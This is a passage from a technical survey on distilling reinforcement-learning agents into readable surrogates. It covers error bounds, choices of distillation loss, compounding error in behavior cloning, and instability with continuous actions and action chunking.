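$$\text{loss}\le 4\,C\cdot\mathrm{MAE}$$

with the MAE measured over the states the optimal policy visits. The coefficient C reflects how much more often some other policy could visit a state than the optimal policy does, added up over the discounted future. It is never below 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the loss bound is at least 400 times the MAE. If some policy can reach states that the optimal policy never visits, C can be infinite, and the bound then gives no guarantee at all. A competent Cart Pole controller never lets the pole fall, so this is the normal situation for a surrogate fitted to a good teacher's play.

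### Cheap flips and decisive ones

Farahmand tried to explain the opposite of the surrogates' failures: why agents often play almost perfectly even though their value estimates are still far off. A moderate error doesn't change the agent's choice when the best action is worth much more than the next best. When the two are close in value, the error may change the choice, but the agent then loses little value.

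How much this helps depends on how common small gaps are. If the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most a constant times $t^{\zeta}$, Farahmand's bound on the loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$ instead of ε. With ζ = 1, halving the worst error cuts the bound to a quarter. In a simulated random walk along 500 states, the loss shrank roughly in proportion to the error raised to the power 1.85. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves a bound of the same form.

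Schaul and colleagues' agents show that choices can flip with little effect on scores. Late in training, about 5% of their choices still changed with each update, although their scores had leveled off. The comparison with a surrogate is imperfect, because those agents kept learning and each flip might last only a few updates, whereas a finished deterministic surrogate makes the same mistake every time it returns to a state.

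The dangerous flips happen in the few states where the choice of action decides the episode. In the racing game Enduro, steering left or right matters only when a collision is imminent. Wang and colleagues built a network with separate outputs for V and A, and found that its advantage output responded strongly to the image only when a car was directly ahead. Suppose we have 100 states from such a game, 99 on open road with an action gap of 0.02 and one just before a crash with a gap of 5. A surrogate that chooses wrongly in all 99 open-road states loses a total of 1.98 by the teacher's Q-values, while one that chooses wrongly only before the crash loses 5. The second surrogate has 99% action agreement, and its MAE could be as low as about 0.025, because errors of 2.5 on each action in that one state are enough to cause the flip. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) addresses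 this by weighting each state by its action gap when fitting a policy.

Flips that each lose little value can also add up. The gap is the value lost by one wrong action if the teacher takes over afterwards, but the surrogate stays in control. If it took the second-best action at every step in Seaquest, and the gap stayed near 0.04, the discounted loss at γ = 0.99 would be 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4, over a quarter of the average state value. Similarly, a car in Mountain Car never reaches the goal if it wastes every push, even though each wasted push loses little by itself.

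### When the teacher's own values are wrong

So far, ε has measured the distance from the teacher's true Q-values, meaning the returns its policy would actually earn. But a surrogate copies the output of the teacher's network, which can be quite different. A DQN learns by moving its estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and it uses the same estimates to pick that action and to value it. Wang and colleagues note that this can make the values overoptimistic. Green and Sheppard's Mountain Car teachers, which played well, seem to be an extreme case, with Q-values apparently far larger than any possible return.

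A surrogate that reproduced the teacher network's outputs exactly would make the same choices as the teacher, including its errors. It is harder to work out how much return is lost when the fit is imperfect. If the surrogate is within ε of the teacher and the teacher is within δ of the true Q-values, the bound on lost return becomes 2(ε + δ)/(1 − γ), and no measure of regression fidelity includes δ. The teacher's action gaps are also unreliable. A gap of 0.04 between two outputs does not establish that the wrong choice would reduce return by 0.04, so a change of action that appears to lose little return may lose a lot, or may even improve on the teacher.

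### Three ways to copy a deep Q-network

Rusu and colleagues ran an early test of whether a surrogate should match values or choices. They recorded DQN teachers playing four Atari games, with 5% of actions random to vary the data. They then trained surrogates with the teacher's architecture on 500 hours of play. The surrogates differed only in the loss: squared error on the Q-values, likelihood of the teacher's chosen action, or divergence between action probabilities. Each surrogate then played from 100 positions taken from human experts' games. The table gives their scores as a percentage of the teacher's.

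| Game | Teacher's score | Squared error on Q-values | Chosen action | Action probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 303.9 | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 25.8 | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 16.2 | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 4,589.8 | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

Squared error came last in every game, although Rusu and colleagues report that training successfully minimized it. Their explanation is that a greedy choice can depend on very small differences in Q-values, which carry little weight in the squared error. Matching only the chosen action gives these differences too much weight, because it treats a near-tie as a clear preference, and so may copy noise from the teacher's training.

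Matching action probabilities avoids both problems. Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the loss depends only on the advantages, not on V(s). The temperature determines how large a gap between Q-values must be to noticeably change the probabilities. With two actions and a gap of 0.04, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 51% and 49%, while a temperature of 0.01 gives 98% and 2%. Even at the lower temperature, a gap of 0.001 gives nearly equal probabilities. In image classification, researchers usually raise the temperature to soften the teacher's outputs, whereas Rusu and colleagues had to sharpen them.

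The evidence for this ranking is limited. Squared error failed badly only in Breakout, and in Freeway and Pong the teachers were already close to the maximum score. Rusu and colleagues also used these four games to choose the temperature, which favored the third method. They measured score rather than agreement with the teacher, and a surrogate that earns 155% of its teacher's score in Q*bert is not reproducing the teacher's behavior.

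Later work has mostly adopted the third loss without repeating the comparison. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) and *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) both justify a low temperature on the grounds that Q-values tend to be close together, and *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* still uses the same method. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared many ways of copying a policy, focusing on whose trajectories to train on and how to use rewards, but did not include regression on Q-values.

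Related evidence comes from research on agents that learn Q-values from rewards instead of from a teacher. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys this research and concludes that squared error is not always the best choice. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) proves that mean absolute error is a better objective than mean squared error for limiting the loss of the resulting policy. In its experiments with linear models, algorithms that minimized cross-entropy losses could outperform those that minimized squared error.

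### Averaging two valid actions

For continuous actions, *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (2026) found that squared error on the action worked better than a divergence for deterministic policies, while the divergence worked better for policies that draw actions from a normal distribution. Fitting actions directly removes the problem of V(s) swamping the advantages, but it introduces a different one. For a predicted action c,

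$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\big(\mathbb{E}[a]-c\big)^2$$

so the best prediction is the mean of the teacher's actions, whether or not the teacher would ever take that action.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and the teacher steers 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. A surrogate that minimizes expected squared error will drive straight at the obstacle, because steering straight gives an error of 900, while choosing either of the teacher's angles gives 1,800 (right half the time and 60 degrees off the other half). Using absolute error doesn't solve the problem, because every angle between the two has the same expected error of 30 degrees. Fitting a normal distribution by maximum likelihood doesn't either, because its peak is also at zero. A model that assigns probabilities to separate steering angles can represent both options, but the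 surrogate must then commit to one side instead of drawing a new direction at every step.

A deterministic teacher can cause the same problem. It might always pass to the left when the obstacle is slightly to the right of center, and to the right when it is slightly to the left. If both cases fall in the same leaf of a regression tree, the tree outputs an angle near zero.

Fitting values has an advantage over fitting actions here. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and the Q-values for left, straight and right are 10, 0 and 9 in one case and 9, 0 and 10 in the other. A leaf that averages the two cases predicts 9.5, 0 and 9.5, so the surrogate may pass the obstacle on a different side from the teacher, but it will not drive into it.

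## How does a small error rate per step change a whole episode?

A wrong action reduces the reward and also changes which states come next. The surrogate may be less accurate in those states than it was on the recordings, so one mistake can lead to many. The damage depends largely on whether the surrogate can return to states like the recorded ones, and an error rate computed on the teacher's states doesn't measure that.

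### Leaving the recorded states

Supervised learning normally assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption fails for a learned policy, because its actions influence its later inputs.

Recordings of a good Cart Pole teacher contain few steep leans. Suppose a tree fitted to them pushes left where the teacher would push right. The pole now leans a little further than it did in most of the recordings. The tree sorts this state into a leaf whose examples came from smaller leans, where a different push may have been correct. If the tree pushes the wrong way again, the pole leans further still, and the recordings contain even fewer examples of such a lean.

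Distribution shift is the difference between the states a surrogate learned from and the states it visits. Compounding error is the resulting growth of error over an episode. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other machines, describes this as a limitation of every variant of behavior cloning, which fits a policy to a teacher's recorded actions by supervised learning.

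### A 200-step example

Suppose a surrogate chooses the wrong action in 1% of the teacher's states, independently at each step, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The chance that an episode contains no errors is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

If the surrogate gets back to the teacher's path immediately after each error, it makes 200 × 0.01 = 2 wrong choices per episode on average. If it never recovers from the first one, every later step is wrong too, and the expected number of wrong steps is

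$$\sum_{t=1}^{200}\big(1-0.99^t\big)=200-99\,\big(1-0.99^{200}\big)\approx 114$$

The table repeats the calculation for other episode lengths. It also includes a surrogate that goes off course for ten steps with each error, starting with the error itself.

| Steps in the episode | Chance of no error | Wrong steps, corrected at once | Wrong steps, ten per error | Wrong steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
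| 50 | 61% | 0.5 | 4 | 11 |
| 200 | 13% | 2 | 18 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 91 | 901 |

All three surrogates have the same error rate on the teacher's states. Without recovery, the number of wrong steps at first grows roughly with the square of the episode's length. For instance, doubling the length from 20 steps to 40 raises the number of wrong steps from 2 to 7. The growth slows later because a surrogate can't be wrong on more steps than the episode has.

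### Where the square comes from

Ross and Bagnell proved a general limit on this damage. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, let the teacher be deterministic, and let ε be the surrogate's average rate of wrong actions over the teacher's states. (In the previous section, ε was an error in predicted values.) Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le T^2\varepsilon$$

One way to derive this uses the performance difference lemma, which expresses the difference in return between two policies as the sum of what each change of action gains or loses at each step.

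To see why, imagine episodes in which the teacher acts for the first t steps and the surrogate takes over for the rest. At t = 0 the surrogate makes every choice, and at t = T the teacher does. Raising t by one changes who chooses a single action. The teacher has led the way to that state, and the surrogate plays on afterwards, so the change in return is a difference between two of the surrogate's own Q-values. Adding up all T changes gives

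$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi}}\Big[Q_t^{\hat\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q_t^{\hat\pi}(s,\hat\pi(s))\Big]$$

The bracket is zero wherever the two policies agree. Where they disagree, it can't exceed the reward still available, T − t + 1. The expected number of disagreements is Tε and each loses at most T in reward, so the expected total loss is at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the surrogate can err, and the other from how much reward a single error can lose, since the surrogate may never recover from it.

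If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the stated bound. In the 200-step example, this is 201, slightly more than the largest possible return, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible return.

The form of the lemma that Bastani and colleagues used reverses the order, so the surrogate acts first and then the teacher takes over. The loss from a wrong choice is then only what the teacher can't recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that if this loss is never more than u, the surrogate's total loss is at most uTε′, where ε′ is its error rate on the states it visits. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total loss grows only linearly with T.

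Neither form lets us work out, from recordings of the teacher alone, how much the surrogate's errors will change a whole episode. The error rate on the teacher's states is easy to measure, but we can't use it to determine how the surrogate copes after a mistake. Knowing that the teacher can recover helps only if we also know how often the surrogate errs in the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues' DAgger method therefore collects the teacher's actions in those states.

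The quadratic bound can't be improved in general. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last prediction. The formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a case with two possible items, where each error switches the predictions from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With an error rate of 1%, it gives about 76 mistakes in 200 steps, even though half of the errors in the long run correct the sequence.

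### The chance of leaving the teacher's path

For two deterministic policies, we can also bound the chance that they ever diverge. Let both start in the same state and face the same random events. They follow the same trajectory until they first choose different actions, and that must happen in a state on the teacher's path. So the probability of divergence, p, equals the share of the teacher's episodes that contain at least one state where the surrogate would act differently. It can't exceed the sum of the error rates at the individual steps:

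$$p\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t=T\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the probability of at least one error in a 200-step episode is at most 20%, and it is 18% if errors are independent. At an error rate of 1%, the bound is 200%, which is too high to be informative, but the probability with independent errors is 87%.

For deterministic policies, p also equals the measure of behavioral equivalence defined in the first section, the squared Hellinger distance D between the teacher's and surrogate's trajectory distributions. If the total reward per episode lies between 0 and R, the surrogate loses at most Rp on average, because it earns the same reward as the teacher in every episode where they don't diverge.

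The same error rate can produce very different values of p. A surrogate with 99% action agreement is wrong in 1% of states. Those errors could all fall in 1% of the episodes, making p 1%, or be spread out at two per episode, making p 100%.

A simple check on recordings is therefore to count the episodes that match from beginning to end, instead of the states that match. The LunarLander tree described earlier agreed with its teacher on 78% of states, but if its disagreements were independent, it would still be on the teacher's path after ten steps in only 8% of episodes. Harmless disagreements also count as mismatches, so a high p proves that the surrogate doesn't reproduce the teacher's trajectories, but not that it plays badly.

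### Can a better learner escape the quadratic growth?

Ross and Bagnell's bound applies to a surrogate with a given error rate, regardless of how the surrogate was learned. Some learners might avoid the bad cases. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied what any learner can achieve with n episodes from the teacher. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, they pointed out that behavior cloning copies the teacher perfectly in Ross and Bagnell's own worst-case example after seeing a single episode.

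Their setting has a finite number of states, m, with no structure that would let a learner generalize from one state to another. The right action in a state may also differ from step to step. A learner that copies every recorded action can then go wrong only in states it has not seen at that step. On average, these make up a share of at most order m/n of the teacher's visits. Putting this error rate into Ross and Bagnell's bound gives a loss of order

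$$\frac{m\,T^2}{n}$$

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learner can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors. This holds even if the teacher is deterministic and the learner can act in the environment for n episodes, getting the teacher's action at each state it reaches. The learner has no data on what the teacher would do, or where each action leads, in a state that never came up. In the worst-case environment, a wrong action in such a state lowers the learner's reward for the rest of the episode.

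A method by Rajaraman and colleagues reduces the growth from T² to T^1.5 if the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to actions, as a surrogate would if it had the equations of Cart Pole. The method matches how often the teacher visits each state and action after leaving the familiar states, but this requires solving an optimization problem that is intractable in general.

The lower bound describes errors caused by a shortage of data, which is rarely the main difficulty with a surrogate, because the teacher is a program that can play as many episodes as needed. Most of a small tree's errors come from its size, and more recordings won't remove those.

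### When the bound need not grow with the horizon

In 2024, Foster and colleagues reached a more favorable result for behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, which Rusu and colleagues also used to match their teachers' chosen actions. The environment's contribution to an episode's probability is the same for every policy, so minimizing this loss selects the policy that makes the whole recorded episodes most probable.

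The idea is easiest to see if every policy in the class is deterministic and one of them is the teacher's. The best fit then matches every recorded action. Consider a candidate that would diverge from the teacher in a share p of episodes. The chance that it matches n independent recordings anyway is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). With |Π| candidates in the class, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that matches all the recordings has

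$$p\le\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound on p does not depend on the length of an episode. A longer episode gives a bad candidate more chances to go wrong in use, but also more chances to disagree with the recordings. If it takes 1,000 bits to write down a policy in the class, 10,000 recorded episodes limit p to about 7% with 95% confidence, whether an episode has 20 steps or 20,000.

In this simple case, any rule that selects a perfectly matching policy has the same guarantee. Foster and colleagues' theorem also covers classes that contain randomized policies. For a deterministic teacher, it states that

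$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The result depends on several conditions. The table lists them with what happens when they fail.

| Condition | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| The cap R on total reward doesn't grow with T | If each step can earn 1 point, R = T and the loss grows linearly |
| The teacher is deterministic | The loss shrinks only with √n, and with rewards at every step the number of episodes needed can grow with T² |
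| The complexity of the class, ln\|Π\|, doesn't grow with T | If every step has its own separate policy, the bound gains another factor of T |
| The class contains the teacher | Growth with T can return, even with unlimited data |

Cart Pole does not meet the first condition because its maximum return equals its maximum episode length, so its bound is linear in T. Foster and colleagues also proved that no learner can improve on linear growth in general when rewards come at every step, even if it can query the teacher during play and single mistakes are easy to correct.

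A greedy DQN meets the second condition because it is deterministic, but an agent that samples its actions does not. For such a teacher, the main term in the bound depends on how much the value of the sampled actions varies. If no single action changes the expected return by more than a fixed amount, the required number of episodes again grows only linearly with T.

The third condition explains the apparent conflict with Rajaraman and colleagues. Their learner has to find a separate rule for each of T steps, so ln|Π| is proportional to T. If R = T, Foster and colleagues' bound also becomes quadratic in T. A single tree or network used at every step avoids this extra factor of T.

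If the teacher is in the class and the surrogate matches n recordings, the remaining errors fall in at most about ln|Π|/n of the episodes. This is also consistent with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which starts from the error rate alone and so has to allow for errors scattered across all episodes.

To test the prediction, Foster and colleagues lengthened the episodes in several tasks and rescaled the rewards to keep the teacher's return at 1 or below. The surrogate's loss did not grow significantly with the horizon in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, or in the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the more complex policy that longer sequences require. All the surrogates had the same architecture as their teachers, which satisfied the last condition by design.

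In reply to Foster and colleagues, who count data in whole episodes, Li and Zhang (2024) count single labeled states in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. They let the surrogate play, pick one state at random from its episode, label it with the teacher's action, and update the surrogate before it plays again. With N labels, the loss is at most of order μT ln|Π|/N, where μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over afterwards. For behavior cloning with the same number of recorded states, the bound has R in place of μ. In experiments on four simulated robots with 1,000-step episodes, the interactive method matched or beat behavior cloning on several robots with half as many labels.

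Querying a neural network takes the same compute in any state, so this method suits surrogates well. The advantage could vanish in Cart Pole, though, because Li and Zhang take the worst case over all states, and one wrong push when the pole is about to fall can lose the rest of the episode. They also assume that the class of surrogates contains the teacher.

### A tree too small to hold its teacher

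A readable surrogate almost always violates that assumption. Researchers choose a tree with a few dozen leaves because it is much simpler than the network, and usually no tree that small acts like the network everywhere. With enough recordings, no candidate matches them all, so the argument about eliminating candidates fails.

Foster and colleagues mostly leave this case, known as misspecification, to future work, but they do give two results. Suppose the best policy in the class still errs on a share ε₀ of the teacher's states. Behavior cloning that minimizes the number of wrong actions then has a loss of at most order

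$$RT\left(\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+\varepsilon_0\right)$$

and this is tight in general. More recordings shrink the first term but not the second. With R = T, what remains is T²ε₀, the same quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell found.

The other result gives a bound that doesn't depend on the horizon, but it measures misspecification by the chi-squared divergence between whole trajectories, which is much stricter. The divergence is infinite if a deterministic tree disagrees with the teacher in any state the teacher might visit. Even a tree that gave the teacher's action a probability of 99% at every step would have a divergence of 0.99⁻²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 6.5, after 200 steps, and the bound would then exceed the total available reward.

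In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) name distillation into a weaker student as one source of misspecification. They compare the policy selected by minimizing the logarithmic loss with the best policy in the class. If the best policy is at squared Hellinger distance D₀ from the teacher, the selected one can be at a distance of order T·D₀, even with unlimited data. At T = 200, if the best policy is at a distance of 0.001, the selected one could be at a distance of around 0.2.

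Changing the loss doesn't fully solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that minimizes a sum of per-step losses can produce a policy that is worse than the best one by a factor of order T. But their example is extreme, because D₀ shrinks exponentially with T and each step has its own policy. A method that compares the probabilities of whole episodes avoids this factor, but they consider it computationally impractical.

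For a small tree, the larger problem may be D₀ itself. If even the best tree errs independently in 1% of the teacher's states, it leaves the teacher's path in 87% of 200-step episodes, and no choice of loss can change that. The learner can still influence where the errors fall. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner that can't avoid all mistakes must interact with the environment to find out which ones are harmful and compound. A Cart Pole tree, for example, should use its few leaves for states where a wrong push makes the pole fall.

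Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, trained teachers with 64 units in each of two hidden layers on four Gymnasium tasks, then fitted surrogates with 2 to 64 units per layer. Behavior cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 units and got worse as the surrogates shrank. DAgger's use of teacher labels for states the surrogate visits therefore doesn't make up for a surrogate that is too small to represent the teacher's choices.

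Viano and colleagues' method, OVI, also queries the teacher in the surrogate's states, but it uses the answers to learn a value function that it acts on. It only has to represent the teacher's Q-values, which can be simpler than the teacher's policy, for example when the teacher chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions. OVI kept a good return even with 2 units per layer. But in an environment constructed for the purpose, its return approached the teacher's while the distance between their trajectories did not fall. DAgger took longer to reach a good return, but its trajectories moved closer to the teacher's. In Bewley's terms, OVI is better suited to building an agent than to interpreting one.

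Another response to misspecification is to let the surrogate stop. In *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026), the surrogate continues only while a small set of other policies that also fit the recordings all choose the same action. If the policy class is deterministic and contains the teacher's policy, the number of recordings needed doesn't grow with the horizon, as long as the total loss over an episode has a fixed cap. The guarantee also holds in an environment that responds differently from the recorded one, provided the learner has access to the states the teacher visits there. It weakens gradually when the class doesn't contain the teacher's policy. If the teacher is still available, the surrogate could hand over control when the policies disagree instead of stopping.

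## Why can errors grow faster when actions are continuous?

The bounds in the previous section count wrong actions. When the action is a steering angle or a motor command, a surrogate almost never outputs exactly the teacher's number, so nearly every action counts as wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a teacher whose action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. From n exact examples, a learner can reduce its prediction error to about 1/n, but its expected mismatch rate is still 100%. With a mismatch rate of ε = 1, Ross and Bagnell's bound of T²ε exceeds any possible return. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help either, because for a deterministic teacher it also relies on exact matches.

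Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but it adds rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives lower bounds on the loss of learners that fit each step's policy only to data up to that step. In general, this loss is at least of order T times the sum of the estimation error and the rounding error, and more recordings reduce only the estimation error.

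What decides the outcome with continuous actions is how large the errors are and whether the system damps or amplifies them.

### A one-dimensional example

Consider a system whose state is a single number:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t$$

Here u is the action. With no action, the state moves 20% further from zero at every step. The teacher chooses u = −0.7x, which gives $x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t$, so every deviation halves at each step.

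Suppose a surrogate has the right slope but is off by a constant e, so that u = −0.7x + e. Each step adds a new error of e and halves the effects of earlier errors, so the total is at most e + e/2 + e/4 + … = 2e, however long the episode lasts.

An error in the slope is more serious. A surrogate that chooses u = −kx multiplies the state by 1.2 − k at each step, so the state shrinks only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. But a good teacher keeps the state near zero, where even a badly wrong slope produces only small errors in the action. The table compares three surrogates on recordings in which the root mean square of the state is 0.01.

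| Surrogate's action | Root mean square error on the recordings | Deviations multiply each step by | State after 100 steps, starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7x + 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| −0.1x | 0.006 | 1.1 | 138 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 1.2 | about 830,000 |

The surrogate with the largest error is the only one that keeps the system under control. The slope of the action with respect to the state corrects deviations, but squared error measures only the action's value.

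A regression tree with constant leaves has zero slope within each leaf. Suppose the leaves are 0.2 wide, with centers at 0, ±0.2, and so on up to ±1, and each outputs the teacher's action at its center. The central leaf outputs 0, so a state of 0.01 grows by 20% per step and crosses into the next leaf after 13 steps, at about 0.107. That leaf outputs −0.14, which moves the state to about −0.012, and it starts drifting in the other direction. The state never settles at zero as it does under the teacher, but the jumps between leaves provide a coarse correction that keeps it within 0.12 of zero.

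This protection ends outside the recorded range. The outermost leaf outputs −0.7 no matter how far the state is from zero, and beyond 3.5 that action is too weak to bring the state back. Linear formulas in the leaves can represent the slope, but a wrong slope near zero still adds little to the squared error, so training does little to correct it.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

It may not seem surprising that errors grow in a system that is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that they can also grow exponentially in a system that would settle down by itself. They call a system stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

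$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert$$

The effect of any disturbance is assumed to fade exponentially, both when the system receives a fixed sequence of actions (open loop) and when the teacher controls it (closed loop). The teacher and the system are deterministic and smooth, with bounded slope and curvature. The learner sees n recorded episodes but doesn't know how the system responds to actions.

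If the system were also stable under the surrogate's control, the damage would be limited. Provided that the reward doesn't change faster than the states and actions do, the lost return would be at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)\times(\text{total action error on the teacher's states})$$

where L is the surrogate's steepest slope. In the one-dimensional example, 1/(1 − 0.5) is the factor of 2 found above. But stability under the teacher's control does not guarantee stability under the surrogate's.

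Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems that meet all their assumptions. A learner can reduce the total action error on the teacher's states to order εₙ, which shrinks as a power of n. But for any learner that returns a "simple" policy, some problem in the family causes an expected loss of at least order

$$\min\Big\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

where M limits the surrogate's curvature. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A simple policy's action is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that has the same distribution in every state. A smooth neural network fitted with squared error is one example. The result holds however the learner uses the recordings, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and rewards.

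### Why the proof works

The proof uses two systems, each with its own teacher, that produce identical recordings. The state has two main coordinates. In the part of the recordings that could distinguish the systems, the first coordinate stays at zero and only the second varies. The systems respond differently when the first coordinate is not zero, and each teacher would destabilize the other's system.

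Suppose a surrogate matches the recordings and responds to a deviation x in the first coordinate with the action ax. For one choice of the construction's constants, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 + a in one system and by a − 0.9 in the other. The deviation shrinks in the first system only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in the second only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a shrinks it in both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15% per step in either system.

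A surrogate that did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not match the teacher's recorded actions. Without any action, the first system is stable only because its two coordinates influence each other. The teacher's actions cancel the second coordinate's influence on the first, and a surrogate that copies them does the same. The teacher also corrects the first coordinate strongly enough to make up for this, but the recordings contain no examples of that correction.

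The initial error comes from another region, where half the episodes start. The teacher's action there is a nonlinear function that the learner can estimate only to within about εₙ. This error pushes the first coordinate away from zero, and the deviation then grows.

In simulations of this construction, the validation loss of a network trained by behavior cloning fell during training while its cost in 32-step episodes rose. Random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system damps their effects.

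The theorem has two limits when applied to surrogates. First, researchers who fit a surrogate often have a simulator, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knows the dynamics could search only among policies that keep the system stable, although that search might be impractical. Second, the theorem doesn't cover regression trees, because their outputs jump between leaves. An ordinary tree can still fail, though, because minimizing squared error doesn't ensure that the jumps fall where they would stabilize the system.

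### What more flexible policies can and cannot gain

A one-dimensional system shows how a policy can avoid the lower bound. Let $x_{t+1}=\pm\rho x_t+u_t$, where ρ is now a known number greater than 1 but the learner doesn't know the sign. A smooth policy with slope k near x = 0 multiplies deviations by k + ρ or k − ρ, and at least one of these has absolute value greater than 1.

A policy that alternates between u = ρx and u = −ρx avoids the problem, because one of the two actions brings the state to zero whichever sign is correct, and the state then stays there. Choosing between the two actions at random also works eventually, since each step has an even chance of reaching zero, but until then the state grows by a factor of 2ρ per step. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the system's first response. Even a deterministic policy without memory can succeed if it switches abruptly between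 the two actions depending on the size of x.

These policies work against this construction but are not a general method. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved a weaker bound for a broad class of smooth randomized policies, including most mixtures of normal distributions. The loss of policies in this class, measured with more weight on large losses, still grows as 1.05ᵀ, but only up to a ceiling that falls as data are added. The ceiling falls more slowly than εₙ, so the loss in play improves more slowly than the error on the recordings.

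If the system is stable only under the teacher's control, flexibility doesn't help. The loss is then at least of order

$$\min\{2^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ 1\}$$

for some problem, whatever the learner and whatever policy it returns, even one with memory. Apart from constants, an error of one in a million reaches full size in 20 steps. The proof needs the number of state dimensions to grow with the logarithm of T, and in one dimension the tricks above still work.

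Recordings can prevent this growth if the teacher's states are spread out in every direction, rather than confined to a line as in the proof, because behavior cloning can then learn the slope it has to copy. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for smooth policies and a teacher that stabilizes the system, the loss is then at most the error on the recordings times a factor that grows linearly with T, plus a term for states at the edge of the distribution.

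### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking means predicting several actions from one state and carrying them out before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is open-loop stable.

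For example, suppose the true system is $x_{t+1}=0.8\,x_t+u_t$, which settles to zero without input. The surrogate chooses u = 0.4x, which would be a good correction if the coefficient were −0.8 instead of 0.8. If it acts on the current state at every step, deviations grow by a factor of 1.2 per step. Now suppose it plans four actions at once, wrongly predicting that each state will be −0.4 times the one before. The actions are 0.4x, −0.16x, 0.064x and −0.026x, and the state ends at about 0.54x. Deviations shrink because the surrogate responds to the true state only once every four steps, so the system's own damping outweighs the bad feedback.

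Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the squared distance between the surrogate's trajectory and the teacher's is at most a constant times the squared action error on the recordings, regardless of T. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants describing the system and the policies. The result also requires the surrogate's plan to be stable under the dynamics that the surrogate implicitly predicts, although those predictions can be wrong, as in the example.

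Chunking can do harm when the system is not open-loop stable. In the earlier system, where a deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 each step, it grows 4.3-fold over eight steps without feedback.

The experiments followed this pattern. For Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, Zhang and colleagues trained a deterministic network as the teacher and fitted surrogates to 50 or 100 of its episodes. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions without executing them made much less difference. The robot's actions were target positions that a low-level controller tracked, which made the system stable in open loop. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely reduced performance.

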